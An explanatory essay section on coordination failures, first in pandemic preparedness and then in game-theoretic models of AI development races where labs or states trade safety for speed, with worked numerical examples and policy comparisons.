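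Some evidence supports Leigh's point that politicians get little credit for prevention. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. This could also explain why governments that had neglected vaccine capacity before 2020 rushed to buy it afterwards. They could have tried to free-ride during the pandemic too, but by then voters could see the danger.

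Domestic politics also affects travel bans. During the 2009 flu pandemic, 47 states restricted trade or travel, although WHO had advised that this wouldn't stop the disease. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, argues that governments used the restrictions to avoid losing support at home. If so, a government may close its border even when it knows this is useless, and better information from WHO won't persuade it to stop.

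Some failures in the pandemic had little to do with other countries. Brazil, for example, bore much of the harm from its own government's failures. Gazeta News reports that a Brazilian parliamentary inquiry found delays in the government's vaccine negotiations and criticised it for promoting treatments that had not been shown to work.

Domestic politics probably explains more of the shortfall in vaccine capacity than free-riding does, at least in large, rich countries. Small countries have a weaker case for preparing alone, and the poorest may be unable to pay. Free-riding also matters more for surveillance in poor countries, because much of the benefit goes to people abroad. A government that hides an outbreak may be serving its own citizens' interests. In the example above, reporting would cost the country 1 billion dollars, so more far-sighted leaders would not be enough to make it report.

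## AI races in which speed competes with safety

AI differs from pandemics in that the company or country that first builds a very powerful system may gain a great deal, and it can often get there sooner by skimping on precautions. Economists have modelled this as a race in which each developer makes a single choice between speed and safety.

### A race decided by skill and risk-taking

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) set out the first formal model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but when µ is small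 a team can overtake a more capable one by choosing a lower safety level.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

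Take five teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, none of which knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If all choose the same safety level, each wins one time in five. A team that lowers s by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, or 0.005, and each extra win is worth s. The cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs 0.01 × 1/5 = 0.002. Teams therefore keep cutting until 0.005 × s equals 0.002, which happens at s = 0.4. In general:

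Safety = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

The chance of disaster is 60 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If all five took full precautions, each would still win one time in five, and its expected payoff would be 0.2. This is a coordination failure in the broad sense, since no team would keep to full precautions on its own. With only two teams, each already wins half the time and so bears more of the risk it creates. The same cut in precautions then lowers a team's expected payoff by 0.005, and full precautions are in both teams' interest.

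Knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ = 2, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
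| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. If all capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on how far ahead it is. At an enmity of 1, the runner-up would drop every precaution to win, so a leader who is ahead by 0.3 can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without falling behind.

Both patterns have exceptions. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 0.5, disaster occurs 67 per cent of the time with public information and 78 per cent with private information. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking chances. At µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

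### When it helps to know a rival's strength

In this model the slightest lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager 2022, a draft of an article published in 2024) calls this assumption extreme, because luck and the choice of technical approach also affect who finishes first. In its model, two developers each win with a probability that depends on the gap in their performance. A parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, measures how much a small gap matters, and the earlier model is the case in which m is infinite.

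In a constructed example, two teams know that they are equally capable, enmity is 1, and the chance of winning follows a standard logistic curve. Cutting safety by a small amount then raises a team's chance of winning by m/4 times that amount, and both teams settle at a safety level of 2/m. If m is 4, they take half of full precautions. If m is 20, they take a tenth, and in a perfectly decisive race they take none. If m is 4 but both know that one team is ahead by 0.69, the leader raises its safety to 83 per cent and the laggard cuts its own to 36 per cent. The laggard wins only three times in ten, so the chance of disaster is 31 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when the teams are level.

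Learning each other's capabilities therefore makes developers more cautious if they are far apart and less cautious if they are close. Emery and colleagues find that the second effect is larger only in very decisive races. When luck plays a moderate part, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge. They cite the American atomic bomb project, in which the United States took risks partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. But they also note Daniel Ellsberg's point that it kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose, so good news about a rival may not be enough to slow a project.

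The race generally becomes more dangerous when the model allows losers, as well as the winner, to cause a disaster. Losers tend to be weaker teams that took fewer precautions. Each developer can also free-ride on others' precautions, since its safety now depends partly on them. In the example with two equal teams and m = 4, giving the winner's and loser's precautions equal weight lowers safety from 50 to 25 per cent.

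### Racing when the prize is not worth the risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. A disaster harms every firm, whichever one caused it.

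When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, they put more of it into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. If there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. That number also determines whether giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer or more dangerous.

This example has the same elements, with invented numbers and formulas. Winning safely is worth 100 to a firm, losing to a safe rival is worth nothing, and a disaster costs every firm 100. If a firm puts a fraction *a* of its resources into speed and wins, its AGI causes a disaster with probability *a*. Its chance of finishing in any year is proportional to what it spends on speed. The firms discount the future at 5 per cent a year. If they spent everything on speed, AGI would take two and a half years on average.

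A win is worth 100 × (1 − a) − 100 × a, or 100 − 200a. The firm's return on speed is therefore proportional to a × (100 − 200a), and a little more speed adds 100 − 400a. But reaching AGI also ends the race, so the firm gives up U, the value of its current position. In equilibrium these are equal:

100 − 400a = U

A firm with worse prospects in the race (a lower U) therefore takes more risk. The industry's total resources are the same in every column of the table except the last, where they double.

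| Firms | Share spent on speed (also the chance of disaster) | Average wait for AGI | Value of the race to each firm | Chance of disaster with twice the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 16 years | 38 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 11 years | 11 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 25% | 10 years | 0 | 25% |
| 6 | 27.7% | 9 years | −11 | 28.4% |

Each extra firm reduces the others' chances of winning the prize but not their losses in a disaster, so U falls and every firm moves resources into speed. The critical number of firms is three here and, in general, 2 plus the prize divided by the loss from a disaster. If the loss were ten times the prize, even three firms would be too many.

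With six firms, each expects to lose 11 and would prefer that there were no race. But a firm that dropped out while the others carried on as before would still be exposed to their disasters, and would expect to lose 18. In an account of the paper from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of its authors work, Dziuda explains that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". If a rule bound all six, they would do best to put about 6 per cent of their resources into speed, and each would expect to gain 3.

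Extra resources bring AGI closer. If the firms expect to gain from its arrival, this raises U and they are more careful. If they expect to lose, this lowers U and they take more risk. In the example, doubling the resources of a lone firm reduces the chance of disaster by 3 percentage points, whereas doubling those of six firms raises it by less than 1. A limit on computing power would therefore always delay AGI, but could make it more dangerous in an industry with few firms.

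### Mergers, promises and a public project

One policy that follows from these results is consolidation. In the example, merging six firms into two would lower the risk from 27.7 to 22.4 per cent. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capability. This goes against the usual aims of competition policy, and consumers could lose if prices rose or firms innovated more slowly.

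A merged firm would also ignore the harm to the public. Suppose a disaster cost the public 900 on top of the firm's 100 and, for simplicity, that only the firm gained from success. A planner would put about 4 per cent of resources into speed, while a monopolist would still put in 15.5 per cent.

The Harris School of Public Policy explains that firms can sometimes gain by committing themselves to caution, because rivals respond by slowing down too. If one of the two firms in the example commits to spending 20 per cent on speed instead of 22.4, its rival cuts its own spending to 21.9 per cent and both are slightly better off. If the first firm instead commits to 10 per cent, the rival spends 20 per cent and the chance of disaster falls to 17 per cent, but the cautious firm's expected gain falls from 10.6 to 7.3 while its rival's almost doubles. A rule holding both firms to about 11 per cent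 would give each an expected gain of 15.7.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can sometimes help. In the example, a government adds a third developer that has the same resources as each of the two firms but spends only 10 per cent of them on speed. If the firms get nothing when it wins, they treat it as another rival and raise their spending on speed to 23.1 per cent. The overall risk still falls, to 20.8 per cent, because the careful developer sometimes wins. If the government would share the technology on terms worth 50 to each firm, the firms spend less on speed, 21.4 per cent, and the risk falls to 19.3 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore depends on what the government promises the firms if its project wins.

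### How much of the rush comes from the prize

Racing firms ignore part of the danger they create, and they also want to beat one another. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the two in a model of three laboratories. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power goes into making AI more capable, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1 per cent.

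If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, over 90 per cent of the difference in risk disappears. The contest accounts for less of the difference if he removes the neglect of shared danger first, and its average share over both orders is 65 per cent. That average is 44 per cent when the starting risk is 25 per cent instead of 75.

These figures describe a scenario, and the 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would devote half their computing power to capability research. A weaker contest could not have produced a race that fast in his model, so the large share of the blame attributed to the contest partly reflects the speed he assumed.

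Requiring every laboratory to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, instead of 5 per cent, lowers the risk only from 75 to 53.6 per cent, because the laboratories still race. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House that provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, and Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. A single laboratory that adopts the slower pace achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partway.

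The race also slows to the coordinated pace if every laboratory publishes its discoveries immediately. When everyone has the same discoveries, nobody can get ahead, and each laboratory is exposed to all the danger that its own research adds. Such publication differs from the public information in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams learn how strong their rivals are but cannot copy them. Actual open-source releases are slower and less complete, and they can help foreign rivals that aren't party to any agreement.

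### If second place pays

Developers in these models take risks largely because winning is worth much more than losing. A report from RAND, an American research institute, discusses whether an early lead in AGI would last. On one view, rivals would imitate the leader and invest until they caught up, as they have with earlier technologies. On another, AGI might let the leader keep its advantage permanently. A developer who believes the first view has less reason to take risks. In the six-firm example, if each loser received 50 from a rival's safe success, the chance of disaster would fall from 27.7 to 21.1 per cent, and each firm would expect to gain 16 instead of losing 11.

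Firms can also gain too much from moving second. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can deploy an AI system now or test it and wait. Early deployment may win customers, but it also shows a rival whether similar technology is safe. Depending on the circumstances, the firms may deploy too soon or wait too long.

In a made-up version, two firms have built essentially the same system, which has a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe. Deploying it for a year earns a firm 20 if it is safe and costs the firm 50 in compensation if it isn't, so the firm loses 1 on average. If the system proves safe, the firms share a profit of 40 the next year. The table gives each firm's expected payoff. In the middle column, private tests show for certain whether the system is safe, and a firm that deploys alone this year takes 30 of next year's 40. In the right-hand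 column, tests show nothing and the firms always split the 40 equally.

| | Good tests, early firm gets more | Useless tests, equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 14 each | 0 each |
| Only one deploys | 20 for that firm, 7 for the other | 13 for that firm, 14 for the other |
| Both deploy | 13 each | 13 each |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms deploy although both would do better by testing first. The right-hand column is a game of chicken, in which each firm would like the other to find out whether the system is safe. If both wait, they learn nothing and abandon a system that would probably have been profitable.

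Choi and colleagues find that both firms may also deploy early simply because each expects the other to, which they attribute to "fear of missing out". This is a coordination failure in the strict sense, so if the firms could reassure each other, both might wait. In the model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after a year and prevent further harm. This assumption is reasonable for many products, but not for a system whose failure would kill everyone, since no rival would survive to learn from it.

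### If safety sells

The models also assume that precautions only slow a developer down. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Arms Race* objected that a team may need some kinds of safety for its system to work well in the real world. If, in the five-team case at the start, better performance made up for half the speed a team loses through its precautions, cutting corners would give it only half as much advantage. The teams would then raise their safety level from 40 to 80 per cent, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 per cent.

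Customers may pay for safety too. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build products on another company's AI bear costs when it goes wrong, so the provider can charge more for access to a safer model. Competition between these customers generally increases the provider's investment in safety.

The model leaves out catastrophic risks, where this incentive is probably much weaker. Customers quickly notice a system that gives wrong answers every day, but they can't easily tell whether a precaution has lowered the chance of a global disaster from 2 per cent to 1, and most of the benefit would go to other people. Longer testing also takes time, even when it improves the product. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. The report adds that several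 leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

### If some have less to lose

In the models of Armstrong and of Bueno de Mesquita, a disaster is equally bad for every developer. Real developers may disagree about how bad it would be, or expect others to suffer most of the harm. If each of the two firms in the AGI example lost 50 instead of 100 in a disaster, they would accept a 28 per cent chance of one instead of 22 per cent. A country that trusted its defences, or a company that could escape its debts through bankruptcy, might take such risks even if its rivals were cautious.

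Developers in these models also cannot change course once they have chosen. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that the model of Armstrong and colleagues therefore raises no questions about whether rivals can observe and respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, so each can make its restraint depend on what the other does.

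## When a shared disaster stops an AI race and when it does not

Recent models give different results on whether rivals in an AI race would hold back to avoid a disaster that would ruin the winner along with everyone else. In one, a worse disaster makes the race more wasteful but does not slow it. In others, a bad enough disaster makes restraint stable, or makes each side stop regardless of what its rival does. The models differ mainly in what happens to the risk when only one side holds back.

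### How the disaster drops out of the decision

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan considers two states that could each deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe, and it is then worth V to the state that deployed it. Tan lets the other state have a share of V but expects that share to be close to zero, so the formulas here leave it out. If the system is unsafe, both states lose D:

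Deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second = −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first is better than coming second if V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

In an invented example, deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each state 100. Each state would rather deploy first than come second once V passes 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only once V passes 37.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If V is 30, the state that deploys expects to lose 6, but it deploys anyway because it would expect to lose 20 by coming second. A worse disaster widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss. If the disaster cost each state 1,000, the upper end would rise to 262.5 and the lower end would stay at 12.5. In the original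 example, a planner who counted both states' losses would wait until V reached 62.5.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive. The payoff from waiting is then about zero instead of −20. With the same numbers, a state would strike first only if V exceeded 37.5, and this threshold rises with D.

The size of the disaster cancels out, but its probability still matters a little, because the winner also loses the prize if its system is unsafe. If the chance of safety fell from 80 to 40 per cent, each state would want to be first only once V passed 25. By this formula, even a small disaster would make both states wait somewhat longer if it convinced them that their systems were much less safe. Tan, however, argues that small disasters will not slow the race, since the winner would still take everything.

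The cancellation also requires the two systems to be equally safe. If a state thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 per cent chance, it wants to deploy once V passes 6.25, partly to stop the rival from deploying first. A worse disaster makes it want to deploy even sooner. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and notes that the heads of several AI companies have justified racing on such grounds. By the same arithmetic, a state that trusted its rival's system more than its own would wait longer, and a worse disaster would lengthen the wait. If it gave the rival's system an 85 per cent chance of being safe, it would wait until V reached 18.75.

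Tan models a race already under way, in which each state assumes the other will accelerate, so his comparison leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. When V is 30, two states that both held back would lose nothing, and a state that was sure its rival would hold back would do the same.

This has some justification if AGI keeps growing more valuable. Each state can foresee that the other will want to deploy when V reaches 37.5, so it would rather deploy slightly earlier. Its rival can foresee that too, and the same reasoning keeps moving deployment earlier, until V is only 12.5. The argument is weaker if V may never reach the level at which deployment is worthwhile, and a worse disaster makes that level harder to reach.

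### A race that both sides could avoid

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a model that allows for joint restraint. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI first, and it receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

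In this constructed example, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30 per cent. The table gives each country's expected payoff for two values of c.

| | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 46 for that country, 14 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent, which is worth 16. When c is 10, that gain outweighs the cost, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, neither wants to be the only one to accelerate, and they are in a coordination game. In general, the switch happens when:

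c = (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

The disaster therefore has to outweigh only the 16 that a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, not the whole difference of 80 between first and second place.

Even so, joint acceleration remains stable however large c becomes. Once one country has accelerated, both incur c whatever the second does, so the second gains 16 by accelerating too. As in Tan, c cancels out of the second country's decision, but here it does so only when the rival is already racing.

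A worse disaster still helps, because it reduces how much the countries need to trust each other. A country does better to hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is greater than 16/c. This threshold is about 53 per cent when c is 30 and 10 per cent when c is 160.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already argued that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The United States might race because it believes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If both beliefs are true, they argue, a race could cause a great-power war and a loss of control over the AI, so the reasons for racing are also reasons to cooperate.

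Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. If c were 30 when one country accelerated and 50 when both did, a country facing an accelerating rival would gain 16 by following but lose 20, so it would hold back. Racing would no longer be stable, and neither country would need assurance from the other.

Their report also considers a race with many rounds, in which a country can accelerate after seeing its rival do so. Suppose that c is 10, that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and that the countries earn nothing until it does. A country that accelerates first has an advantage for only one round before its rival responds, so the advantage is worth 1.6 instead of 16. That is less than c, so the countries can cooperate even though a single-round race would be a prisoner's dilemma. But if the rival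 needed ten rounds to notice, there would be a 65 per cent chance that AGI arrived in the meantime. The advantage would then be worth 10.4, which is more than c, and a country would again gain by accelerating first.

### A separate breaking point for each state

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that the prospect of a bad enough disaster can stop a state from racing even if its rival continues. In their model, each of two states either races to build superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to take full precautions. Only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, so the overall risk depends on which state wins.

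A state that pauses is less likely to win, but it still can. When two equal states compete for a winner-take-all prize and technological uncertainty is low, a state that pauses while its rival races wins 18 per cent of the time. Pausing also lowers the total risk from 15 to about 12 per cent, whereas in Tan's model a state that waits does not reduce the total risk.

The table applies the paper's formulas to this case. The last two rows show how bad a catastrophe has to be before a state pauses, measured as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

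| | Equal states | State well ahead | State well behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if both act alike | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| Pauses if its rival pauses | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Pauses even if its rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

If the two states are equal, both race when the catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. When it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, they are in a coordination game, where each does best by matching the other's choice. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

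When one state is well ahead of the other, only one of them may pause. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the leading state pauses and the one behind races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The risk of catastrophe is then about 6 per cent. Both states pause if a catastrophe is more than 3.6 times as bad as winning is good.

Equal states pause more readily if losing is less bad. If the loser of a safe race got 30 per cent of what winning is worth, the thresholds would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. With the original prize but double the technological uncertainty, they would fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners would then have less effect on who wins.

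Roussel and colleagues use these results to argue for a moratorium on superintelligence. But even when both states pause in their model, one of them goes on to build superintelligence safely. The results therefore support taking full precautions more directly than they support a ban. The 15 per cent risk is a judgement based on expert surveys, and the paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban.

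### Two firms that can speed up or slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to develop AI slowly enough for safety research to keep up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would do this voluntarily.

Each of two firms can develop at any speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (a race) and can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in safety research or in public institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. As long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Above it there is a hazard, which can rise as the firm moves further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns:

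Profit = exp(αA − βB)

A firm's profit therefore rises with its own capability at a rate set by α and falls with its rival's at a rate set by β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

In the paper's main illustration, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and the discount rate r is 3. The model has no fixed unit of time. If one unit is ten years, racing raises a firm's profit by 20 per cent a year, while a racing rival reduces it by 10 per cent a year. The firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year, and safety advances at half the speed of a race.

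If both firms keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year and there is no risk. If both race, profits grow by 10 per cent a year until a disaster happens. The hazard starts at zero and rises as the firms leave the threshold behind. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount, and here that is 9 per cent a year. The present value of each firm's profits, in years of its initial profit, is then:

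Pacing = 1/(0.30 − 0.05) = 4.00

Racing = 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09) = 3.45

In the model's own units, these values are 0.400 and 0.345. Racing therefore destroys about 14 per cent of the firms' value.

A 14 per cent loss is small for such a dangerous race. With these numbers, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent within five years and 80 per cent within ten. The firms lose so little because they discount the future heavily, and the calculation leaves out harm to anyone else. If the public discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, then even with a constant hazard of 9 per cent a year, the expected harm to the public would be three quarters of the harm from an immediate disaster.

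Whether the firms race or pace depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% a year | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower cutoff is the 5 per cent of profit growth a year that each firm gives up when both slow down. The upper cutoff is the 10 per cent a year that a leading firm loses when it slows down alone, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. At a hazard of 9 per cent, slowing down is worthwhile only when both firms do it.

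Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a firm that has reached the safety threshold and leads its rival by the equivalent of one year of racing. If the leader slows to match progress on safety, the rival catches up in two years. If both firms then keep to that pace, the leader's profits are worth 3.70 years of its current profit. If both race after the rival catches up, the leader's profits are worth 3.40 years. Racing from the start is worth 3.45 years, so the leader slows down only if it expects the rival to do the same after catching up.

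Firms can also wait so long that pausing no longer benefits them. Systems already above the safety threshold remain dangerous during a pause, which has to last until safety catches up. In the example, if the firms were tied and safety needed more than about 13 years to catch up, they would do better to keep racing.

Faster safety progress makes restraint less of a sacrifice. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of racing speed instead of 50, the effective hazard would fall to 4.5 per cent, but the cutoffs would fall further, to 2 and 4 per cent. Because the hazard would exceed both cutoffs, racing would no longer be an equilibrium, even though it would be less dangerous than before.

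The model assumes that firms know exactly where the threshold is, which makes restraint easier. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, people cooperated much less when they were unsure of a threshold's location. The model also assumes that firms care only about lost profits, which makes restraint harder. Firms would be more willing to slow down if they also cared about harm to the public or had to pay for it.

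### Why hidden models make restraint harder

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the new capability is invisible to the rival and creates neither profit nor risk.

Two firms that have been pacing can then each threaten to race if the other is caught cheating. But a firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps it even if the rival races from then on. In the example, the lead from each year of secrecy raises the cheating firm's later profits by about 5 per cent, so cheating is more attractive the longer it can stay secret.

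With a constant hazard of 9 per cent a year, pacing survives in the example if the lag is no longer than about six years. With a hazard of 6 per cent, the limit is less than eleven months. These figures depend on treating one unit of time as ten years. If everything in the industry happened ten times as fast, the limits would be about seven months and one month. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because a firm gains nothing by racing even if its rival never finds out. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails no matter how open firms are.

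Companies can therefore gain by committing to openness. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator, such as METR, which tests AI models, inside each company. The evaluator would report progress before release, giving a company that cheats less time to build a lead. This would make restraint possible but not guarantee it, because joint racing is also an equilibrium however quickly cheating is detected.

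Such openness usually made the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams could not react to one another. But firms that can change speed can use the same information to reward restraint and respond to cheating.

Outside evaluators would be less useful if they could see only some of a company's work, or if the rival doubted their reports. An AI system might also cause harm before its release, a possibility this version of the economic model excludes. A company that cheated would then bear some of the risk sooner, so cheating would be less attractive.

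### Waiting in order to learn

Another reason to hold back is that the technology may become safer with study. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states competing to master a risky technology. In each period, a state can deploy what it has or wait, and waiting may bring the knowledge to deploy a better version more safely. A disaster harms both states and is always worse than losing the race.

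This simplified version uses invented numbers. Two equal states can deploy a technology now, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, or study it until one of them can deploy it safely. A disaster means a loss of 100 for each state, and losing the race means a loss of 30 in one case and 60 in the other. The table gives each state's expected loss.

| | Losing costs 30 | Losing costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
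| Both wait | 15 each | 30 each |
| Only one deploys now | 20 for that state, 44 for the other | 20 for that state, 68 for the other |
| Both deploy now | 32 each | 44 each |

When the harm from losing the race is 30, each state waits if it expects the other to wait, so this is a coordination game. At 60, each deploys immediately whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm from losing stayed at 60 but the risk of disaster rose from 20 to 35 per cent, a state's expected harm from deploying alone would rise from 20 to 35. That is more than the expected harm of 30 to each state if both wait, so the game would become a coordination game again.

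This also means safety research can make disaster more likely. Suppose losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 60, deploying now carries a 35 per cent risk of disaster, and both states are waiting. If research cuts that risk to 20 per cent, both will deploy immediately, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 20 per cent. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. They find that safety improvements reliably reduce the overall danger only once the technology is already fairly safe, and that this point comes sooner when the rivals are more hostile.

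In their model, a close race is also not always the most dangerous kind. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is much weaker, the lagging state uses the risky technology only if it catches up. But according to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is fairly close behind a very hostile rival is willing to cut corners on safety, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Roussel and colleagues' model has a similar case, in which a cautious leader faces a reckless rival.

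### Does one side's pause lower the risk?

Tan thinks his results differ from RAND's because RAND models a decision made before the race begins, while he models a race already under way. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are also already racing and can still agree to slow down. Another possible explanation is that a side benefits from pausing only if its own pause lowers the total risk. The table compares the models on this point.

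| Model | Effect of one side's pause on the risk | Effect of a worse disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | None, because the rival deploys at the same risk | More deployment at a loss |
| Abraham and colleagues | Prevents it if the rival also holds back, otherwise none | Joint restraint becomes stable, but so is a race |
| Roussel and colleagues | Lowers it, even if the rival races | Each state eventually pauses whatever its rival does |
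| Fudenberg and Koh | Lowers it if the firm leads, until the rival catches up | Pacing becomes stable, and eventually racing is not |

The proposed rule explains much of the disagreement, but it is too simple. "Worse" also has a different meaning in the last row. In that model, a firm hit by disaster loses only its future profits, so a disaster can become more likely but not more severe for the firm.

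A pause is worthwhile for a firm only if the reduction in risk is worth more than the advantage it loses. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leading firm that slows down avoids a 9 per cent annual hazard for a while but gives up 10 per cent of profit growth.

The rule also has to account for the rival's response. If two firms are tied and one pauses, the other can keep racing and the risk is no lower. But the firm still racing then controls the risk alone, and a disaster would end its profits too. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firm that pauses can sometimes rely on its rival's self-interest for protection. In their model, this limits the probability of disaster in any equilibrium if safety advances at more than half of racing speed and the firms discount the future heavily enough.

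Restraint can benefit a country or firm even when it has no effect on the risk. In the many-round version of the RAND model, a country may earn more from ordinary AI products if it develops them at the baseline pace, which alone can be a reason not to accelerate. In Choi and colleagues' model, discussed earlier, firms sometimes wait so that a rival will find out whether a product is safe. The rule is therefore best understood as a condition for fear of disaster to restrain a race, taking the rival's response into account.

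The effect of a pause then depends on which systems create the danger. If every developer's system adds to it, each can remove its own share by stopping. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation. If the danger comes only from the most advanced system, the leader's pause matters, but a developer far behind contributes nothing by pausing unless it first catches up.

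These models all have two sides, but several companies may be close to the frontier at once. If three firms were tied and only the most advanced system was dangerous, two could pause and the risk would stay the same as long as the third kept going. An agreement to slow down would then have to include all three, and any firm that later caught up with them.

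## Coordination failure or disagreement about the risk

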